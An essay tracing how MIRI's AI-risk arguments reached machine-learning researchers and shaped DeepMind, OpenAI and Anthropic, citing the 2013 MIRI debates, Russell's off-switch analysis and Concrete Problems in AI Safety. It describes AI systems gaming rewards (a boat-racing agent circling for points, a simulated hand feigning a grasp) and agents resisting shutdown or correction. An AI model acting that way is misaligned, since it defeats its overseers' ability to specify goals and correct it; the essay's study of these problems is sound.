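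In an October 2013 conversation that Open Philanthropy later published, Muehlhauser said that the easiest and fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". At the time, a reasonable person could deny that a narrow task such as sorting photographs had much to do with general intelligence. Muehlhauser's view meant that he was running a safety organisation with almost no standing in the field it expected the danger to come from.

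### What each side knew of the other

Around 2011 a critic on LessWrong wrote that essentially no academics believed the Institute was doing high-quality research. Yudkowsky had recently said that most of what people need to know to build Friendly AI is a rigorous understanding of AGI. The critic argued that, if so, AI researchers should have been able to recognise good work on it, and they did not.

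A defender replied that David Chalmers had called the Institute's decision theory a major advance, although Chalmers was frustrated that nobody had presented it properly to philosophers, and that a few other academics had found the Institute's staff helpful. The defender conceded that the Institute had no PhDs on its staff and published little. He added that Yudkowsky was reluctant to release work he thought relevant to building AGI, which was the work most likely to impress a machine-learning researcher.

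MIRI's publication record improved, but researchers who trained neural networks would have found little in it to use. MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) lists four papers aimed at journals, on subjects such as embryo selection, arms races and safety engineering, and four chapters in an academic book on the singularity.

Many people in machine learning knew just as little about the Institute's subject. In January 2013 Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher who was helping to set up a centre for studying existential risk, wrote in the *New York Times* that even an uncertain danger from AI deserved attention. Eyal Dechter replied in *Is AI scary?* (2013), on the blog of a machine-learning group that is now at Princeton. He summarised the singularity as "the idea, I guess" that clever machines would build cleverer ones, and wrote that he was not remotely worried. He considered his view informed because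 he had spent months working on an AI algorithm that was in some way evolutionary.

Price had asked whether people should bet their grandchildren on the problem staying too hard. Dechter's experience was good evidence about how hard the next few steps were, but much weaker evidence about the following decades.

Muehlhauser repeatedly encountered this attitude. In a later exchange with the Stanford graduate student Jacob Steinhardt, which MIRI (2014) published in paraphrase, he described AI researchers who told him that AI was 300 years away and then admitted that they had read nothing about the question. When he asked them to measure past progress by the skilled work that had gone into it instead of by years, they said they had never thought of that.

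Suppose researchers have done 10% of the necessary work in fifty years. At a constant pace, the rest would take another 450 years. But if the amount of work done each year has doubled every decade and keeps doubling, the rest would take only about 33 years. These figures are invented, and nobody knew what fraction of the work was complete, but they show how someone could arrive at an estimate of 300 years simply by assuming the field would not grow.

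Steinhardt defended the researchers, arguing that people had a terrible record of predicting technology far ahead, so it was sensible to find the next fundamental difficulty and work on it, whether AI was 20 years away or 100. Muehlhauser objected that the date matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to work on AI safety or on biological threats. Steinhardt agreed that the date should influence which field a person enters, but said it should not influence which problems they then work on. His answer also suggested an easier way to recruit researchers, since they might take up a good safety problem without changing their minds about the date.

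### MIRI turns to mathematics

In its strategy for 2013, MIRI (2013) announced that it would leave more of the public outreach to groups at Oxford and Cambridge and put more effort into the mathematics of Friendly AI. It was hard to hire people for strategic research, because few knew enough to do it, and hard to interest academics in it, because it depended on assumptions they might not share. A mathematician could understand a clearly stated problem quickly and enjoy it without caring about AI. MIRI was pleased that Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, had commented on one of its draft results within hours.

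The best-known of these problems was the Löbian obstacle. It concerns an AI that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the new version will act safely, where the new version will also act only on what it can prove. The old version could approve its successor if it could prove that whatever the successor proves about the safety of its actions is true. But by a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, a consistent formal system of the relevant kind can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" only for statements that it can already prove, so it can't prove in general that its own proofs are reliable. A simple version of the AI can therefore approve only successors that use a weaker system, and after enough rewrites the system can't be weakened any further.

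MIRI held five workshops that year. According to the research part of MIRI's *2013 in Review*, 35 researchers attended, most of them under thirty. Fifteen had doctorates, nine in mathematics and four in computer science, and only three participants were assistant professors or above. Muehlhauser thought MIRI had published about as much Friendly AI research in that one year as in the previous twelve or so.

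He was less satisfied with what followed. The workshops introduced many people to the problems but led to less independent work than he had hoped. Participants who treated a problem as an interesting puzzle tended to move on to related puzzles that were no use for Friendly AI, so he again needed people who cared about the danger. Accomplished researchers often complained that MIRI's work was not formal enough or took too much effort to understand. MIRI had moved closer to academia in 2013, but mainly to young mathematicians, while Google was hiring the people who trained neural networks.

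### Opaque parts in a safe machine

On 27 October 2013 Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met Karnofsky, Steinhardt and the biophysicist Amodei. Karnofsky had called the meeting because he, Steinhardt and Amodei kept telling one another that MIRI's strategy was bad without being sure what that strategy was. The participants edited and paraphrased the transcript before releasing it. MIRI (2014) also published a summary of twelve disagreements. Steinhardt drafted it, Yudkowsky thought the draft put his views badly, and the published version gives Yudkowsky's own wording beside Steinhardt's.

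Yudkowsky held that the builders of a safe AI would have to design for safety from the ground up. Muehlhauser compared this to autopilot software, whose engineers choose a different architecture from the start because they need guarantees about how it will behave. Amodei asked which parts of the AI the requirement covered. Nobody fully understood how existing image-recognition systems worked, but he doubted that this would make an AI that used them dangerous. He asked Yudkowsky whether a Friendly AI could include a vision module capable of guiding a plane or a robot, if Google released one within ten or twenty years.

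Yudkowsky's answer was mostly yes. He was basically happy with a learned vision system if people understood the learning algorithm, because the system would supply beliefs about the world without deciding what to do. He wanted much more rigour wherever the AI chose its actions or modified itself, since an error there could permanently change its goals. He would not accept a system of programs that rewrote one another and sometimes escaped from their test environment. Amodei didn't think Google was likely to build such a system.

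So they nearly agreed on the question Amodei had asked. Yudkowsky objected to the order of construction. He thought a Friendly design would leave room for many parts whose workings were unknown, but that nobody could build a large system out of such parts first and then add a Friendly architecture on top.

His position depended on keeping the opaque parts away from the decisions. But that December, DeepMind described a neural network that learned to play Atari games. It took in the pixels on the screen and estimated how good each joystick move would be, with no transparent planner in between. This was bad news for anyone who shared Yudkowsky's requirements. It also differed from Amodei's example, because the opaque part was now choosing the moves.

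Karnofsky wanted to postpone the hardest questions. He agreed that people would have to answer them, but thought they would do it far better with more advanced AI to experiment on than by pure theory in 2013. Yudkowsky feared that once such AI existed, development would be too fast to leave time for this work. He also doubted that anyone could build an AI that was both extremely helpful with such questions and safe to consult.

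### What a thousand successful tests prove

Steinhardt suspected that Yudkowsky distrusted statistical guarantees altogether. Yudkowsky said he trusted them to do what they promised. If someone draws a thousand times from a barrel without a failure, and every draw is independent and from the same barrel, he would accept that the next draw has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing. A standard formula due to Laplace gives almost the same answer. After *n* successes and no failures it puts the chance of failure next time at

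1 / (*n* + 2),

which is 1/1002 here.

He worried about what he called context change. An AI that becomes superintelligent will meet situations, and have options, that no test included. Let *q* be the share of new situations and *f* the chance of failure in one of them. The overall chance of failure is then

(1 − *q*) / (*n* + 2) + *qf*.

If 1% of situations are new and the AI fails in half of those, the chance of failure is about 0.6%. A million more tests of the old kind would reduce it only to about 0.5%, because they don't change *qf*.

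Steinhardt replied that the world changes all the time, so useful AI would have to be robust anyway, and a system too brittle to cope with change would fail long before it became superintelligent. Yudkowsky countered that evolution had tested the human brain millions of times, but it still goes wrong in environments with high-fructose corn syrup. Steinhardt said that people don't go that badly wrong.

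The argument became sharper when Yudkowsky described an AI whose goal is to produce smiles. At first it makes people happy, because that is the only way it can make them smile. Once it has the power, it covers everything with tiny smiling faces. Steinhardt called this an extraordinarily dysfunctional AI, and Amodei thought it had a very brittle model of the world. Yudkowsky replied that the programmers had made the error. The AI understood the difference between happiness and a picture of a smile perfectly well, and it pursued the same goal throughout. The programmers had misunderstood that goal because, until the AI gained power, trying to produce smiles had led to the same behaviour as trying to make people happy.

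Yudkowsky argued that greater intelligence would not correct an error in an AI's values. When an AI has a false belief, its predictions fail and "reality bites back". But if someone alters a tenth of its values, no observation contradicts the altered part, and the other nine-tenths provide no way to detect the change. Amodei suggested that false beliefs might disable many potentially catastrophic AIs first, so that working well and being safe would go together to some extent. Yudkowsky answered that although a safe AI has to work, an AI can work without being safe.

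Yudkowsky had the stronger argument. Steinhardt's point about robustness explains why a capable AI will have accurate beliefs, which Yudkowsky had already assumed, but not why it would have the goal its makers intended. In December 2016 Amodei, by then at OpenAI, and his colleague Jack Clark described a program that had learned to play a boat-racing game. They had rewarded it with the game's points, expecting it to finish the race. Instead it drove in circles in a lagoon, hitting the same targets as they reappeared, and scored about 20% more than human players without finishing. The program was far too weak to hurt anyone, but its designers had made the mistake in Yudkowsky's example.

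Steinhardt was also right that people would have an incentive to solve the problem of specifying goals long before AI surpassed humans, because they would want machines to do things that nobody could describe by hand. When Yudkowsky asked who was working on it, Steinhardt didn't know of anyone working on the full problem, and Yudkowsky expected that to remain true in thirty years. But Steinhardt mentioned research in which a program watches an expert drive and infers what the driver is trying to achieve, such as staying on smooth road. Yudkowsky had not heard of this as a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from rewards. Stuart Russell had proposed the general idea in 1998, and he later based his approach to AI safety on it.

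### "They lost, right?"

Amodei thought the whole debate depended on transparency. If people could see what an AI was planning, they could reject a bad plan and change the design. Yudkowsky agreed that if Friendly AI proved easier than he expected, transparency would probably be the reason. He was not hopeful, because he thought researchers found methods that worked, tried to understand them afterwards, and if that was difficult, gave up and used them anyway. He had once suggested to Bostrom, as an example for a book chapter, that a bank's neural network might reject black applicants by picking up on something correlated with race, and something very similar had since happened.

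Yudkowsky then said that the fashion for neural networks that nobody understood had passed. They were still around, he added, "but they lost, right?" Steinhardt told him they were the hottest thing around. Yudkowsky replied that the newer kind, called deep belief networks, were different because researchers could look inside them and had theoretical reasons for their design. Steinhardt thought the name was new branding.

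This was a year after the ImageNet result. The Toronto network was trained entirely by the old method of adjusting every connection to reduce the error, and nobody could explain its decisions by examining the connections, so it was not one of Yudkowsky's more theoretical kind. Yudkowsky was right that opaque methods would be dangerous, but he misjudged whether they were displacing more theoretical ones. His mistake supports Karnofsky's complaint that MIRI should spend more time with people who worked on AI.

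### The right community

Karnofsky thought Friendly AI was too hard for Yudkowsky and a team he had trained himself, and that it needed to become an academic field like string theory, with many brilliant people working in different places. Yudkowsky said he would be much more enthusiastic if he could picture how everyone could learn to build a Friendly AI without somebody learning to build an AGI five years earlier. Karnofsky replied that governments had sometimes taken control of dangerous technologies, and that people had agreed to hold back until they were ready.

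Yudkowsky also doubted that academics would do the work well. Experts in computer security invent a scheme and then try to break it, but people who proposed designs for Friendly AI almost never tried to break their own. He said that as a beginner he had gone through about ten designs, found the fault in each, and still ended up with a bad one. Steinhardt said his adviser yelled at him for not criticising his own ideas enough, so the skill evidently existed in universities. Karnofsky thought that casual visitors to any new subject say foolish things but improve once the subject earns some credibility. Amodei objected that all of Yudkowsky's evidence came from Friendly AI, the field whose importance was in dispute.

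Muehlhauser found the quarrel puzzling, because he thought engaging academics was a large part of his daily work. The visitors were complaining about which academics MIRI engaged. Karnofsky wanted MIRI to talk to Steinhardt and the people Steinhardt knew, and to rely less on whoever happened to pay attention. Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the job.

MIRI's work on the Löbian obstacle shows a drawback of this choice. Yudkowsky explained that he did not consider the obstacle very important and that it might never arise in the eventual theory of AI. He valued it because he could state it exactly, which made it one of the few problems he could give other people to work on. Steinhardt had heard him say this several times and had still assumed that MIRI thought AI designers would have to overcome the obstacle. If a sympathetic specialist misread MIRI's main publication,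 a machine learning researcher unfamiliar with MIRI was unlikely to read it correctly.

Amodei thought MIRI could describe its problems in ordinary English and let academics formalise them, while Yudkowsky believed he had to solve at least half of a problem before anyone else would work on it. MIRI was also still wary of publishing work that might help someone build an unsafe AI.

Steinhardt met Muehlhauser again in January 2014 and told him that he disagreed with several of the first claims on MIRI's website, including the orthogonality thesis. Steinhardt cared about AI safety anyway. He recommended starting from people's growing reliance on autonomous systems and the harm that badly engineered ones do, then choosing problems ranging from current software to the systems of a few decades later. According to MIRI's record, Muehlhauser had already drafted something similar under the title "Trustworthy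 autonomous programs". Some people he knew feared that this approach would lead researchers to work of very little value. Muehlhauser was willing to try it, but he thought a self-improving machine was a different kind of problem from a self-driving car, because its makers could not keep testing it, switching it off and adjusting it.

### Bostrom's book and the Puerto Rico conference

Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in the summer of 2014, made much the same case as the Institute had. But Bostrom presented the dangers as possibilities to examine and surveyed many responses, whereas Yudkowsky usually wrote to persuade readers of a conclusion. Bostrom was also an Oxford professor. The book came close to the careful philosophical treatment Goertzel had been requesting since 2010, although it did not convince him.

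Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* reached a general audience and some very rich people, including Elon Musk, who recommended it in August 2014 and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Many machine-learning researchers were not persuaded. Andrew Ng, who had helped to start Google's neural-network research, compared the worry to fearing overpopulation on Mars.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had co-founded in 2014, took a different approach by inviting academics, company researchers and people from the existing safety groups to a private conference in Puerto Rico. Hassabis and Legg of DeepMind attended, as did Sutskever, Musk, Russell, Steinhardt, Hibbard and Yudkowsky. Afterwards the organisers published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Hinton, LeCun and Norvig signed it, along with thousands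 of others.

The letter describes AI as a source of great benefits and calls for research on avoiding its pitfalls. It does not mention extinction, hard takeoff or Friendly AI. An accompanying list of research priorities includes control of superintelligent machines, along with unemployment, legal liability, computer security and methods of proving that software meets its specification. Researchers could sign because they worried about superintelligence or because they wanted fewer bugs in self-driving cars.

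Signing only expressed agreement, and agreement had done little to change what Wang or Goertzel worked on. But this time Musk also gave $10 million, and in July 2015 the Future of Life Institute awarded about $7 million to 37 projects, most of them at universities and one at MIRI. A graduate student who accepted the argument in 2012 had almost nowhere to apply, but by 2015 such a student could work on safety under a machine learning professor and publish the results at ordinary conferences.

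### Russell and the off switch

Stuart Russell mattered because students of AI everywhere had learned the subject from his textbook. In a short essay in 2014, he argued that a machine could be dangerous without becoming conscious or hostile, if it competently pursued a poorly specified objective. If a system optimises an objective that depends on only some of the things people care about, it will often push the others to extreme values. A machine told to get its owner to the airport as fast as possible would disregard comfort, the law and other drivers unless someone had included them in its objective.

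This was Yudkowsky's paperclip argument in engineering terms. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Russell's later *Human Compatible* describes the same difference between Russell and Bostrom. Russell's usual example of a superintelligence is Robbie, a household robot that shops and books appointments for a woman named Harriet, but this example leads him to some of Bostrom's most extreme questions.

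He also offered a technical programme, in which the robot should try to satisfy people's preferences, be uncertain what they are, and learn about them from what people do. In 2016 Russell and three colleagues at Berkeley applied this to a problem that Yudkowsky had put to Steinhardt in 2013, which was to design an agent that plans ahead and has no reason to stop people from pressing its off switch. Steinhardt had suggested a program that always halts when it receives a certain signal. Yudkowsky replied that an AI trying to build the tallest possible stack of blocks could leave such a program intact and block the hand that reached for the switch.

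In the Berkeley version, a robot is considering an action whose value to its owner is *U*, which it does not know. If it acts at once, it expects E[*U*], the average over the values it thinks possible. If it switches itself off, it gets 0. If it waits, and the owner lets it continue only when *U* is positive, it expects

E[max(*U*, 0)],

which is never less than either alternative. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting is worth 2 and waiting is worth 6, so the robot has a reason to leave the switch alone.

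The robot's reason to wait depends on its uncertainty about the action's value. A robot that is sure the action is worth 10 gains nothing by waiting, and if its owner presses the wrong button one time in ten, it loses 1 on average by waiting. A robot that has become confident of the wrong values will therefore resist correction when people most need to correct it. This work only partly answers Yudkowsky's challenge, but it addresses the problem he cared about, and it came from the academic field he had expected to ignore that problem. The same year, Russell founded a centre for such work at Berkeley with more than $5 million from Open Philanthropy.

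### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

In June 2016 Amodei and Steinhardt published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Chris Olah, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané. The six worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and they wrote for people who trained neural networks. They described accidents that might befall a cleaning robot:

- It knocks over a vase because going round would take longer.
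- It earns a reward for seeing no mess, so it stops looking.
- It can't ask its owner about every object, and throws away something valuable.
- It experiments with new ways to mop and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- It learned to clean offices, and its habits are dangerous in a factory.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" reviewed existing research on each of its five problems and proposed experiments that a graduate student could run. It acknowledged the debate about superintelligence but argued that researchers could study accidents without invoking extreme scenarios, which tended to make the discussion speculative. Steinhardt, a coauthor, had given Muehlhauser almost the same advice in January 2014.

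Yet much of the content was familiar to MIRI. The robot that stops looking for mess has the same fault as the AI that produces smiling faces, an example Amodei and Steinhardt had found implausible in 2013. The robot in the factory has undergone a context change. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" kept these arguments and dropped the intelligence explosion, the long chain of self-modifications and the demand for proof. That made the problems easy to work on, but it left open Muehlhauser's question of whether a solution for a cleaning robot would still work for a machine its makers could not switch off and adjust.

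### Arguments and events

MIRI deserves only part of the credit for this change. The outreach part of its *2013 in Review* confirms that it had cut its general outreach significantly, so a campaign by its own staff does not explain why machine-learning researchers began to listen in the next two years. Its influence was mostly indirect. Tallinn, who had learned of the problem from MIRI, helped to found the organisation that held the Puerto Rico conference. Bostrom had drawn on Yudkowsky's work for years. Daniel Dewey, a former MIRI research associate, helped Russell to write the list of research priorities, and Christiano had developed his early ideas at MIRI's workshops. Amodei and Steinhardt had learned about Yudkowsky's arguments by spending a long afternoon disagreeing with him.

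Others had reached similar worries independently. As early as 1995, five years before the Institute existed, Russell's textbook ended with a section on what would happen if AI succeeded. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a survey of established researchers who took the risk seriously, includes David McAllester, whose work influenced the chess computer Deep Blue. He considered it inevitable that machines would design better versions of themselves and called the prospect incredibly dangerous. There is no sign that he got this view from the Institute.

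The timing suggests that progress in neural networks, more than Yudkowsky's arguments, turned machine learning researchers toward safety. He had been making his case since about 2003 with very little effect on the field. Researchers began to take it up within three years of the ImageNet result, when their own systems were improving quickly and companies were competing to hire them. But the neural network boom of the late 1980s produced no comparable body of safety research, so success alone doesn't make people think about runaway goals. In 2014 a researcher who became uneasy could find a worked-out argument in Bostrom's book, and much of that argument came from the Institute's circle. The field might not have turned to safety in those years without the neural network results, but it probably would have done so without the Institute, somewhat later and with more attention to ordinary malfunctions.

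The disagreements of October 2013 had been partly resolved by then. Karnofsky and Amodei had said it was relatively easy to get people to rally behind safety, while Yudkowsky had said it was hard. Karnofsky and Amodei were right that respected academics would work on safety if someone described the problems well and paid for the research. Yudkowsky had also predicted that nobody could convince the field that human value is fragile. The letter and *Concrete Problems* succeeded without requiring anyone to believe that, and some computer scientists kept objecting that the case for extinction rested only on logical possibility.

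MIRI adjusted to the field in turn. By late 2016 it was dividing its research time between its 2014 mathematical programme and a new one, led by Jessica Taylor, on making advanced machine-learning systems safe. It still wanted solutions that would work for a superintelligence, while most of its new colleagues in companies and universities were content to start with existing systems. Neither the open letter nor *Concrete Problems* called for an end to making those systems more capable.

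## What followed from ties with DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenCog never got far enough to show whether befriending an AGI builder makes the resulting system any safer, but three later companies did. People who had taken the Institute's warnings seriously founded and financed DeepMind in 2010, helped start OpenAI in 2015, and left OpenAI to set up Anthropic in 2021.

### An introduction to Peter Thiel

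Before he had a company, Shane Legg argued with Yudkowsky in blog comments in 2008, and the Institute awarded him a $10,000 prize for the doctorate he completed that year, according to *Shane Legg*, a page on Kris Yotam's wiki. He met Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former game designer, at a lecture on AI safety, as TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on The Infinity Machine* (2026) recounts. Legg, Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman planned a London company that would build an AGI.

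Few investors were interested in DeepMind in 2010. Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel, according to a review of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis on the blog Millicosm. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history based on interviews with more than 80 people, also credits Yudkowsky with the introduction. Hassabis had prepared for a year and planned to start by talking about chess, which he knew Thiel loved and had himself played at a very high level as a boy. Thiel and his venture firm invested £1.4 million (about $2.25 million) and became DeepMind's first major investors.

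Tallinn's money came later. He told Semafor for *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023) that he had been a sceptic until he spent four hours with Yudkowsky at an airport restaurant in March 2009. He has said that his fund joined only DeepMind's second and third investment rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. He also served as a director. The Cognitive Revolution's interview with him, *Pausing the AI Revolution*, gives two motives for his AI investments: to support the teams most likely to make AI safe, and to have a voice in organisations that might take too much risk.

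Yudkowsky's reason for making the introduction is less clear. He had considered most AGI builders harmless in 2008, so it may have seemed a small favour. The Institute had paid two programmers to work on OpenCog, whereas the introduction cost it nothing and almost certainly did far more to advance AGI.

DeepMind's founders believed they were uniquely placed to protect the world because they understood the danger. Hassabis hoped to gather the best researchers into a single project. In an interview recorded in April 2026 for the podcast Manifold, Tallinn described the plan as building a comfortable lead, stopping at some point, and using the lead time to work on safety. This resembled Yudkowsky's local strategy, but with a well-funded company in place of a tiny non-profit. The plan needed a large lead, because a company only two months ahead could spend at most two months on safety before a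 competitor caught up.

### What Google agreed to

Hassabis used to tell his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, because he thought that was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. He changed his mind for two reasons. First, Thiel had declined to invest further by late 2012 because he had decided the field was too expensive and too mainstream, according to a LessWrong review of Mallaby's book. Second, Hinton and his two students had auctioned their new company among Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind. DeepMind dropped out early, and Hinton and his students stopped the auction at $44 million, while bids were still rising, because they wanted to work for Google.

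DeepMind's founders set two conditions for a sale. Nobody could use their technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists had to oversee any AGI. Google accepted and offered $650 million. Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg offered the founders a bigger payout but would not agree to the conditions, according to Metz and colleagues.

This is the best early example of someone from the Institute's circle getting a safety promise from a large company. According to the LessWrong review, though, Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could supply enough computing power, and he turned Zuckerberg down because Zuckerberg seemed to think AI was no more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. Mallaby had unusual access to DeepMind's people for *The Infinity Machine* (2026), so his account of these motives is well informed but largely reflects their version of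 events.

Neither condition held up well. The ethics board first met on 14 August 2015, at SpaceX. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended, heard DeepMind's plans, and were backing OpenAI within four months. In Mallaby's account, Hassabis felt that they had double-crossed him. DeepMind later spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021 without granting one. TBPN Digest reports that Mallaby acknowledges Hassabis has slipped on the commitment about military work. In February 2025, Google dropped its public promise not to build AI for weapons.

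DeepMind's founders had the most bargaining power just before they sold the company to Google. Afterwards Google owned it and paid for its computers, and the founders could threaten little except to leave.

### A warning that produced a competitor

Hassabis alarmed Musk about AI over lunch at SpaceX around 2012. Musk said he wanted to colonise Mars as a refuge from dangers on Earth, and Hassabis answered that this would work unless superintelligent machines followed people there. Musk had not thought of that, and soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology. By July 2015 he was arguing about it with Google's Larry Page at a birthday party. Page looked forward to a world with many kinds of intelligence in which the best would win, and called Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans. Musk had also tried to buy DeepMind before Google did. Metz and colleagues conclude that Musk built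 his own laboratory partly because he thought Page was badly wrong and partly because he was angry at having lost DeepMind.

Sam Altman, who then ran a start-up incubator, came to OpenAI with similar fears. Early in 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He thanked Amodei, Karnofsky and Muehlhauser, among others, for reading drafts. In May he told Musk in an email, which later came out in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he doubted anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first".

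Altman accepted that AGI was dangerous and hard to stop, and concluded that he should help build it. Anyone who distrusts the current leader can reason the same way. Suppose five people each believe AGI is coming regardless and that they would handle it better than whoever is ahead. At most one of them can be the most careful, but all five have the same reason to start a project, and each new project gives the others less time. The Institute's warnings did little to protect against this reasoning, because its own plan up to 2013 rested on much the same argument.

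People from the earlier dispute then tried to make OpenAI safer from within. Amodei joined in 2016. Tallinn offered to pay for safety research and regularly met Amodei and others, although he never put money into OpenAI. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky ran, granted OpenAI $30 million, and he joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money.

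In November 2023, after Karnofsky had left OpenAI's board, four directors dismissed Altman because they no longer trusted him. One of them, Helen Toner, had once worked at Open Philanthropy. Investors objected, most of the staff threatened to leave with him, and within five days the board agreed to reinstate him. The directors had the legal power to remove a chief executive, but they could not keep the company running without its staff and investors. Karnofsky, with one board seat and Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant, had been in a much weaker position than these four directors.

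### Altman's remark about Yudkowsky

On 3 February 2023 Altman posted that Yudkowsky had, in his opinion, "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had got many people in the field interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when AGI was far outside mainstream opinion, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI (reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023). Altman added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

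*Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023), a reposted news article, suggests that Altman may have been trolling. He had a motive to needle Yudkowsky, who two months earlier had more or less accused him and his peers of bringing about human extinction. Even if Altman was trolling, the claim about DeepMind is accurate. Reporters and Mallaby both describe the introduction to Thiel.

The claim about OpenAI is harder to check. Altman was there, so his word is some evidence. The thanks on his blog confirm that he was consulting people from the Institute's circle that spring, but they do not show that Yudkowsky's arguments were decisive. Musk's quarrel with Page and his loss of DeepMind would have given him a reason to start a laboratory anyway, though he might not have cared who controlled AI if nobody had frightened him about it.

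The claim that Yudkowsky did "more than anyone else" is very hard to believe. Hinton and his students did more to convince companies that neural networks were worth buying. Yudkowsky made no technical contribution to their work or to the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which eight people at Google published in 2017.

### Anthropic's case for building

Amodei began working in machine learning in 2014 at Baidu, in a laboratory led by Andrew Ng. There he saw speech recognition improve steadily as he gave the networks more data and computing power. At OpenAI he applied this lesson to text and led the work on GPT-3, released in 2020.

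Dario Amodei was unhappy that OpenAI had taken a billion dollars from Microsoft in 2019, because he thought the money was making the organisation too commercial. Five people told Metz and colleagues that Amodei and other researchers asked the board to push Altman out. When that failed, they left, and about fifteen of them formed Anthropic in 2021.

In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, Anthropic's founders gave their reasons for building powerful models. They expected AI to improve rapidly whatever they did. They also thought researchers needed large models to study some dangers and to make some safety methods work. For instance, a model that criticises another model's answers has to be good enough to understand them. Wang had made a similar point in 2012. Anthropic also hoped that a company at the frontier could influence policy and other companies' habits in ways that outside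 critics couldn't.

The argument depends largely on the first of these reasons. If the frontier moves at the same speed with or without Anthropic, the company can do its safety research without making anyone worse off, but if Anthropic makes other developers move faster, the research has to be worth the time lost.

Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million, but had mixed feelings about it. He thought it was great to have a safety-focused company, but he told Semafor that "this is proliferation", because another competitor might speed everyone up. He refused a board seat because he thought it would conflict with his work for the Future of Life Institute. He argued for giving one to somebody he trusted, Muehlhauser, who was by then at Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser served on the board until 2024.

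Tallinn said he aimed to "displace money that doesn't care", but the displaced investors could still put their money into other AI companies. Suppose, using invented proportions, that other investors would have supplied 80% of the $124 million anyway. The round then gives Anthropic about $25 million that it would not have had, and frees about $99 million of other people's money. If they put half of that into other AI companies, the industry ends up with about $74 million more than it otherwise would have. In exchange, the careful investor gets some say in one company. That influence certainly shrank, since Amazon and Google had committed $6 billion to Anthropic by the end of 2023.

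The release of ChatGPT shows how a careful company can unintentionally speed up a careless one. In 2022 Anthropic held back its chatbot, Claude, over safety concerns. According to the LessWrong review, OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT that November because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar. Once the public had embraced ChatGPT, Mallaby writes, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled". Anthropic gave up the lead by waiting, but its decision to wait did not slow OpenAI, which was reacting to what Anthropic was able to release.

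### One method with two uses

Some of the safety research at these companies would have pleased almost everyone in the earlier dispute. In 2017 Christiano, Legg, Amodei and three colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to teach a program a goal that nobody can write down. A person watches two short clips of the program's behaviour and picks the better one. A second network learns to give each clip a score *r*, so that the chance of a person preferring clip A to clip B is

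e^*r*(A) / (e^*r*(A) + e^*r*(B)).

If clip A scores 2 and clip B scores 1, the network predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. The program then practises whatever earns high scores, while people judge new clips to correct the network. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these choices, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

This made progress on the problem of specifying goals, which Steinhardt and Yudkowsky had discussed in 2013. It also confirmed one of Yudkowsky's fears on a small scale. A simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera instead, because the people judging the clips approved when it only looked as if it was grasping the object.

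The same method made language models much easier to sell. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a small model trained on human choices to answers from the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT used the method later that year. So a paper by three people with links to the early community helped make AI follow instructions and helped start the commercial race. Tallinn told Manifold that much technical safety research had helped capabilities, and that "sign uncertainties are everywhere". He meant that people can be fairly sure their work will have an effect without knowing whether it will be good or bad.

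*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had six authors, who also took different paths. Amodei and Olah helped found Anthropic, where Olah leads research on the inner workings of neural networks. Schulman led the training that turned OpenAI's language model into ChatGPT. Christiano ran a safety team at OpenAI, left to start a safety non-profit, and later joined the US government's AI safety institute. Steinhardt became a professor at Berkeley. Both supporters and opponents of working with AGI builders could cite these careers as evidence.

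A safety team inside a company also depends on its employer. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team to work out over four years how to control superintelligence, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both of the team's leaders left in May 2024. One of them, Jan Leike, complained publicly that safety had taken second place to products, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

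### If the introduction had not happened

People who think the friendships did good can point out that the heads of three leading AI companies have all said their product might kill everyone, that the companies employ hundreds of people to prevent this, and that some of the methods work. AGI could have come from a hedge fund or an advertising company where nobody had heard the argument about AI risk. Critics can reply that the Institute's circle found DeepMind its first investor, gave Musk and Altman a motive to start OpenAI, and supplied Anthropic with money and a director, and so helped advance a technology its members thought would probably be fatal.

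Both readings assume that the companies' leaders are sincere. Tallinn, who knows several of them, believes that many are. But he also pointed out that acknowledging the danger helps a leader hire, since many of the best researchers believe the danger is real and would not respect someone who dismissed it. He took the enormous sums Zuckerberg has paid for researchers as some evidence that dismissing the risk makes hiring more expensive. Leaders may therefore say that AI could kill everyone because they believe it, because it helps them recruit, or both, and we can't tell which from their statements alone.

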